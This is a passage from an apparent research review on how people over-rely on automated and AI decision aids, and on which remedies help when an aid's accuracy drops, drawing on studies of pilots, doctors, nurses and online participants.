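| Trip planning | 258 online participants | 47% | 46% |

In the art and dermatology studies, both led by Küper and published in 2025, the AI was wrong in five of 24 cases. Wrong advice harmed the dermatology professionals less than the non-experts in the art study because the professionals took less notice of the AI in general, not because they were better at telling good advice from bad. They corrected only 10% of their mistakes when the AI was right, compared with 31% in the art study, and gave up 15% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, compared with 33%. Both groups were slightly more likely to abandon a right answer for bad advice than a wrong answer for good advice, although the cases with wrong advice may have differed in other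 ways.

If someone's own answers are right half the time and they switch answers at the rates in the art study, an AI helps them on balance only if it is right more than about 52% of the time. At the dermatology professionals' rates, the threshold is about 60%. The professionals' caution would limit the harm from a failing AI, but they also got little benefit from it while it worked. In the art study, the participants who best resisted wrong advice also tended to do worse when the advice was right.

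The trip-planning study shows how easy it is to blame an AI for errors that people would have made anyway. The task came in six versions, some much harder than others. Wrong advice made little difference to people's accuracy, which varied across the versions in much the same way before and after they saw it. Accuracy after the advice ranged from 21% to 72%, and a reader who saw only those figures might wrongly conclude that some versions made people far more vulnerable to bad advice.

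In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, researchers who tested nurses with an AI report that the nurses did not reliably recognise when its predictions were right or wrong. Poor predictions cancelled out strengths that the nurses had over the algorithm. The researchers think this happened because the AI changed how the nurses thought about their patients, not because the nurses lacked effort or deliberately left the decision to the AI. If so, telling them to try harder would not have helped much. Similarly, some of the students in the spacecraft simulation opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

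Like the dermatology result, this result concerns right and wrong predictions rather than a lasting drop in accuracy, but it is still relevant to such a drop. Clinicians who can't tell a wrong prediction from a right one at the time have to wait for patients' outcomes, which may take months to arrive or go to a different department, to learn that an AI has become less accurate.

### Errors that feed back into the data

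Outside the laboratory, a model's predictions can also alter the outcomes that people would use to check it. For example, the American property website Zillow publishes an estimate of each home's value, called a Zestimate, which buyers and sellers look at when they agree a price. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) analyses what can happen when developers regularly retrain such an algorithm on recent sales.

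If an estimate is too high and a buyer pays more because of it, the sale seems to confirm the estimate. The algorithm is then trained on that sale and becomes overconfident. The error also spreads to the estimates for other homes. When a home sells for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rise by $2,000 or more. In the paper's mathematical model, the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear if buyers and sellers understand this loop and allow for it.

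A careful buyer who compares an estimate with recent sales nearby is therefore partly checking the algorithm against itself, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty did when they checked their GPS by plotting its positions on a paper chart.

In practice the loop may do less damage than this suggests. Three economists, Fu, Jin and Liu, studied the same kind of loop in real data, using the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment. The declaration of a national emergency in March 2020 suddenly disturbed the market. If errors reinforced themselves, the disturbance should have lasted, but it faded within a few months. Fu and colleagues concluded that the loop exists but does not produce persistent errors.

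The pandemic was a real change in the conditions a deployed model worked under, unlike experiments in which researchers insert wrong answers. The estimates recovered, but that doesn't show that buyers noticed anything wrong with them. New sales and regular retraining could have corrected the algorithm while its users relied on it as much as before.

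## What strengthens or weakens over-reliance, and which remedies work?

Repairing or retraining an aid can restore its accuracy, but until then users have to protect themselves by relying on it less. In the engine-monitoring experiments, people missed more failures when they had other work to do and when the monitor's accuracy stayed constant. Researchers have since tested other influences and remedies, mostly with isolated failures or a steady mix of right and wrong advice. These experiments show whether people catch an error, but rarely how they adjust when errors continue.

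### How much of the work the aid does

In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder used a flight simulator to test two decision aids for pilots whose aircraft were affected by ice. Nine pilots had a status display, which described the problem, nine had a command display, which recommended a response, and nine had no aid. The command display is a higher level of automation because it handles more of the decision-making. Each pilot flew 20 approaches.

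Pilots with a status or command display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. One likely reason for the difference between displays is that pilots with a status display still had to work out a response, which gave them a chance to notice that something was wrong.

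In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares highly automated aids to tall trees, which fall harder. He draws on the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which people with more automation performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. He notes that the same studies showed only a weak link with situation awareness, which doesn't prove that a loss of awareness caused the poor performance.

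He also describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm of the kind used in space. Some people steered it by hand, some had an orange line to guide them, and some had an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice and six runs with perfect automation, the system used wrong coordinates on the seventh run, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. People with the autopilot had performed best while it worked, but they handled the failure worst. The line alone helped in normal runs and did little harm when it was wrong.

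In the spacecraft simulation, by contrast, automation bias did not depend on how much of the work the aid did. The 42 students with an aid in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment used three versions of it, which did different amounts of the work. The most automated version did cause problems when students had to go back to manual control. All three versions gave a diagnosis, so the most important factor may be whether an aid offers a conclusion at all.

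These experiments tested isolated failures, but they suggest that a lasting drop in accuracy could change which design is better. Suppose pilots using a command display respond well in 95% of cases when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, while pilots using a status display respond well in 90% and 65%. If both displays are right 90% of the time, pilots respond well in 90.5% of cases with the command display and 87.5% with the status display. If accuracy falls to 60%, the figures are 77% and 80%, so the status display becomes the better choice. This assumes that pilots would keep handling wrong commands as badly as they did at first, but repeated errors might teach them to do better.

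Showing people the data behind an aid's advice may reduce the harm from a failure while still letting them use the advice. In another experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. It worked perfectly for several blocks of traffic and then recommended a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft too close together. Half of the participants had an extra display with a side view of the aircraft and their altitudes. The display improved performance slightly while the aid was right and greatly reduced the harm from its first failure.

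Such a display helps only if its data are correct. The controllers could see a conflict that the aid had missed, but a faulty altitude sensor would have caused errors in both the aid and the side view, and the controllers would have been misled.

### Self-confidence and stated accuracy

Self-confidence is one of the few influences that researchers have studied while an aid's accuracy changed. In the ship experiments, students weighed the aid's accuracy against their own. More self-confidence should reduce over-reliance after the aid's accuracy drops, but it also leads people to reject good advice before the drop.

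In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. An AI system's advice was right for eight reviews out of ten. Participants thought it had been right for about 5.8, and that they themselves had been right for about 6.5 with its help. They had actually been right for about 6.4. They judged themselves accurately on average, but underrated the AI so much that they thought they were outperforming it. The same opinions would have helped them if the AI's accuracy had fallen to 50%.

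An official accuracy figure can also influence people. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, gave people an aid that was 75% accurate while they did another task. They told some participants that it was 90% accurate, some 75%, and some 60%. One experiment lasted two days and another four.

People who had heard the high figure expected too much at first, but after the first day their estimates no longer differed from the aid's true accuracy. Those who had heard the low figure underestimated the aid throughout both experiments. The figures had little effect on use of the aid, which generally stayed the same or increased with experience.

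Someone who is told that an aid is 90% accurate, and then uses it when it is only 75% accurate, is in a similar position to a user with an outdated accuracy figure. The result suggests that experience can correct such a figure within a day. But these people had never used the aid when it was more accurate, so they had only a number to unlearn. In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, a stated figure did change reliance, perhaps because the participants never learned which answers were right.

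If a company announces that its aid has become less accurate and later fixes it, users may go on underrating it for days, because the low figure had a lasting effect in this experiment. They probably would not use it less, though, since the figures had little effect on use.

### Accountability, fatigue and attitudes to technology

In a laboratory study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had earlier found no significant effect when they held airline pilots accountable in the simulator. Pilots may already feel accountable for whatever happens on a flight, in which case the experiment would have added little accountability.

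Neither experiment involved a lasting drop in accuracy, but accountability could help after such a drop if it makes people check more and catch an error sooner. The extra checks take time, and most reveal no errors while the aid is still accurate.

In 2011, Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Manzey tested whether tired people check an aid less. Participants ran the spacecraft simulation by day and again at night, after more than 20 hours awake. When tired, they were more careful with the aid and less prone to automation bias. They also did worse on the secondary tasks and had more trouble working without the aid, which suggests that they compensated for their tiredness by concentrating on the main task. People may make this effort for one night when they know that researchers are watching, but a ship's officer is less likely to make it on every watch for years.

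General attitudes to technology have been poor predictors of reliance. The 2011 aviation experiment found no effect of technology-related complacency on monitoring, and *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) notes that earlier studies could not predict people's reliance on AI from their general readiness to trust.

In Srinivasan and Thomason's own experiments, trust at a particular moment was a much better predictor of reliance. Doctors accepted 26% of an AI system's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Across levels of trust, the correlation between trust and the rate of switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. These figures need not conflict with the low correlations that Patton and Wickens found across individual people. Srinivasan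 and Thomason averaged over many decisions at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between people and makes a correlation look stronger.

### Warnings and practice with failures

The simplest remedy is to warn people that an aid can be wrong. Participants in the engine-monitoring experiments, Skitka's first experiment and the spacecraft experiments had all heard such warnings, and many still missed failures or followed wrong advice. The warnings may have prevented some errors, but these experiments had no unwarned group for comparison.

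In the follow-up with 144 students, Skitka and her colleagues varied the instructions. Training that explained automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible explanation is that a wrong instruction from the aid can remind people of the warning, while nothing prompts them to check when the aid gives no alert.

Practice with failures does more, because it shows people what a failure looks like. Jürgen Sauer and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 45 people. Each trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control system. For one group, the aid worked perfectly during training. For another, it detected every fault but gave some wrong diagnoses. For the rest, it failed to detect some faults. A week later, everyone worked with the system for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure.

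People who had practised with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did. Bahner and colleagues likewise found in the spacecraft simulation that practice with missed faults did not protect people against a wrong diagnosis.

One explanation is that the two kinds of failure call for different habits. People have to check the system while no alarm is on to catch a missed fault, but they have to look up the readings for the reported fault after an alarm to catch a wrong diagnosis. Practising the first habit doesn't train the second. People may also conclude that only the alarm is unreliable. Someone who has learned to watch for faults that the aid misses might feel relieved when it reports one, and be less inclined to question its diagnosis.

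Researchers who study simple warning systems similarly distinguish between acting on an alarm and relaxing when there is none, and failures can affect the two differently. But Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray found in 1996 that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every main function, which is sensible whichever result is more typical.

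The training in the experiment also made sure that students noticed the aid's failures. Students had to write down every fault, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit. They would learn much less if the aid failed during training without their noticing.

Practice takes training time, and it could make people distrust a good aid. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that failures affected trust and checking more than correct advice did, so a few staged failures could outweigh much good performance. In Sauer's experiment, however, the differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test.

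In all of this training, the aid was dependable apart from occasional failures. The training may therefore teach people to expect a failure now and then and to go back to relying on the aid afterwards. After a lasting drop in accuracy, they need instead to notice that failures have become common and change how they work. Trainees could practise this if the trainer lowered the aid's accuracy halfway through a session and left it low, but these studies did not test that.

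### Showing confidence case by case

People can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which answers to doubt. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter addressed this in 2006 with an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half had a display of the aid's current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

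Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence that showing confidence is better than giving only an overall reliability figure. Every group had some information about reliability, so the experiment doesn't show how much each kind helped on its own.

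People use the confidence display to decide when to override the aid, so it can mislead them if the confidence figures become wrong. Suppose an aid correctly shows 95% confidence on half of its cases and 65% on the rest. A person who is right 75% of the time alone should follow the aid on the first half and trust themselves on the rest, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. If the aid's accuracy then falls to 60% on the cases where it shows 95%, and to 55% on the others, a person who keeps to this rule will be right only 67.5% of the time, which is worse than working alone.

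| What the person goes by | Right answers before the change | Right answers after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display, not updated | 85% | 67.5% |
| Overall figure of 80%, not updated | 80% | 57.5% |
| Own judgement only | 75% | 75% |
| Confidence display, updated correctly | 85% | 75% |

In this example, the outdated display does less harm than the outdated overall figure because it still leads the person not to follow half of the aid's answers. But a machine-learning model may report high confidence in every unfamiliar case. If this aid showed 95% on everything after the change and was right 57.5% of the time, the person would follow every answer.

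Srinivasan and Thomason had people answer science questions with an overconfident assistant. The formula that generated its answers made it right about 80% of the time when it displayed 95% confidence. Overall it was right 64% of the time, slightly less often than people working alone (67%). Participants learned the right answer after every question, and low trust was more common with this assistant than with the well-calibrated ones. So people who see outcomes can learn to discount a display that overstates its confidence. However, the assistant was overconfident from the start, so participants had not first learned to depend on a correct display.

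### Telling people that something has changed

An aid could flag cases it was not built for instead of giving a confident answer. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues tested how 130 people worked with an image classifier that was meant only for cats and dogs and showed low confidence when it was wrong.

In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to correct the labels on 15 pictures. Five labels were wrong, and a yellow border marked each of these as low confidence. The wrong labels were on pictures of cats and dogs for one group, and on pictures of other small mammals, such as squirrels, for the other.

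People corrected the unfamiliar animals faster, in 9.1 seconds on average compared with 9.6. But they corrected slightly fewer of them, 4.25 out of 5 compared with 4.57. They also felt they better understood how the model worked. Harris and colleagues suggest that these people may have become complacent because the model correctly marked all its errors on unfamiliar animals, but warn that the difference was small and could be due to chance.

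Some participants checked only the pictures with yellow borders, which was the best strategy here but would fail if the model began making confident mistakes. Others checked every picture anyway, and one complained that this "defeats the purpose of the algorithm".

Real detectors give false alarms. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* describes a score from 0 to 100 for how familiar a case is to a health model. The researchers set it so that 95% of familiar cases score at least 90, which leaves one in twenty below that.

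Suppose a hospital uses this score on 1,000 scans, 10 of which are unfamiliar, and all 10 score below 90. About 50 familiar scans will also score below 90, so five out of six low scores are false alarms, and staff may learn to ignore them. If the hospital then buys a new scanner and half of its scans become unfamiliar, about 525 in 1,000 will score below 90, and only 25 of these will be false alarms. A single low score means little, but a jump in the share of low scores from 6% to more than 50% is strong evidence of a lasting change. Someone has to count the low scores to notice the jump, and a doctor who sees one scan at a time may not be counting.

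A score like this detects unusual inputs, so it would miss a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. In the court example, defendants looked the same after the court began sending text reminders, so the score would have stayed high.

Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested a more direct prompt in 2020. In their online experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. They could let the drone inspect automatically or do the inspection themselves, and the accuracy of the automatic inspection depended on the weather. When people's choices suggested that they trusted the drone too much, the system gave them a cue to reconsider. Okamura and Yamada tried four kinds of cue, and each improved the calibration of people's trust compared with no cue.

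This test comes closer than most tests of remedies to the problem of a lasting drop in accuracy, because accuracy changed while people were using the drone. The prompts also appeared only when there was a reason for them, so users had fewer to ignore. But a system can give such a prompt only if it can detect that its accuracy has fallen, which the Royal Majesty's autopilot could not do.

### Teaching people about machine learning

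Another approach is to teach people why models fail. Chiang and Yin tested short tutorials in 2022. After an interactive tutorial about the particular model they were using, people who were good at the task themselves relied less on its wrong advice about unfamiliar cases. The tutorials did not change how much weaker performers relied on the model, perhaps because they couldn't find a better answer even when they knew it might be wrong.

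He and colleagues had people look for an AI's mistakes. Participants first judged ten hotel reviews with the AI's help. Most then did eight "debugging" exercises, in which they decided whether the AI was right and corrected the highlighting that showed which words had influenced it. After each exercise, they learned what they had missed. They then judged ten more reviews. A control group went through the same stages without the exercises or feedback.

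The exercises did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. Among those who did them, the rate of switching to the AI's answer after a disagreement fell from 34% to 28%, and the share of correct final answers fell from 67% to 63%. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so relying on it less made their results worse. Switching fell more, from 39% to 29%, when the exercises began with the AI's mistakes.

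The exercises may not have caused these falls, because the changes did not differ significantly between the groups, including the control group. If the exercises did cause them, people may have been responding reasonably. The AI was right in 80% of the ordinary reviews but only 50% of the exercises, and participants learned whether it was right only during the exercises. Anyone who took the exercises as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI was no better than chance. People whose training concentrates on an aid's mistakes also need to learn how rare those mistakes normally are.

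In Liu and colleagues' experiments with defendants and biographies, some participants could change details of a case, such as a defendant's age, and see how the model's prediction changed. These interactive explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate, although participants in both tasks about defendants found the model's help more useful.

In those tasks, people with the interactive version were more likely to name age and race as important, and less likely to identify the details that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. This is a serious drawback after a drop in accuracy, when people need to disagree more often and be right when they do. These results also show why designers shouldn't judge an explanation by how useful people say it is.

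### Help that adapts to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason argue that an assistant should adapt its help to how much its user trusts it. In their study, members of the public answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses. Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

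When trust was above 8, the assistant added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. In these cases, the measure of over-reliance was 10–23% lower and final accuracy was 8–20% higher than for people who got no such reasons. When trust was below 5, the assistant instead gave an argument for its answer. People then rejected less of its correct advice, and their accuracy improved.

Always giving explanations worked less well. When the assistant always argued for its answers, doctors' final diagnoses were less accurate than when it gave no explanations. With the overconfident assistant, people who always saw reasons for doubt did worse in high-trust cases than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason think people stop examining reasons for doubt closely if they see them every time.

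A mandatory ten-second wait before the final answer also improved people's decisions on science questions when their trust in the AI was high. The wait gave them no new information, so it can only have helped them use what they already knew. But when trust was low, showing a message that the AI was "thinking" did not make people more willing to accept good advice.

These remedies slow people down, since participants had to wait 10 seconds for each pause and 15 seconds for each supporting argument. They also require measuring how much the user trusts the assistant. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which few people would tolerate at work, and the researchers could not predict high or low trust accurately enough from behaviour alone.

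A lasting drop in accuracy would create a worse problem, because the assistant responds to the user's trust without checking whether it is justified. Suppose a user's trust is at 9 when the assistant's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. At first the assistant gives reasons for doubt, which the user needs. As errors accumulate and trust falls below 8, it stops giving them. If trust falls below 5, it starts arguing for its answers, half of which are now wrong, to a user who has correctly learned to doubt them. This is an untested prediction, because the assistants' accuracy in these experiments did not change during use. A safer system would also track the assistant's recent accuracy and offer supporting arguments only while accuracy remained high.

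### Effects and evidence compared

Few of these factors and remedies have faced a change in accuracy during use, as the last column shows:

| Factor or remedy | Direction of effect | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher level of automation | Better results while the aid is right, usually worse when it fails | Isolated failures |
| Higher self-confidence | Less reliance, on good advice as well as bad | Accuracy that changed during use, and constant accuracy |
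| Overstated accuracy | Estimates too high for about a day, little effect on use | Constant accuracy |
| Understated accuracy | Estimates too low for days, little effect on use | Constant accuracy |
| Accountability | Fewer errors among students, no significant effect among pilots | Isolated failures |
| Lack of sleep | More careful checking, worse performance on other tasks | Isolated failures |
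| General attitudes to technology | Little or no effect | No lasting drop |
| Training about automation bias | Fewer commission errors, no change in omission errors | Isolated failures |
| Practice with failures | Fewer errors of the kind practised, little protection against others | Isolated failures |
| Display of the underlying data | Much less harm from a first failure | Isolated failures |
| Case-by-case confidence | Better decisions while the confidence is correct | Confidence that varied during use |
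| Flags on unfamiliar cases | Faster but slightly less accurate corrections | Constant accuracy, every error flagged |
| Prompts to reconsider | Better calibration, if the system can detect the drop | Accuracy that changed with the weather |
| Tutorials on machine learning | Less over-reliance among people good at the task | Familiar and unfamiliar cases |
| Debugging exercises | No better calibration, possibly more good advice rejected | Constant accuracy outside the exercises |
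| Interactive explanations | No gain in accuracy, more mistakes when disagreeing | Familiar and unfamiliar cases |
| Explanations and pauses adapted to trust | Better decisions, but slower | Constant accuracy |
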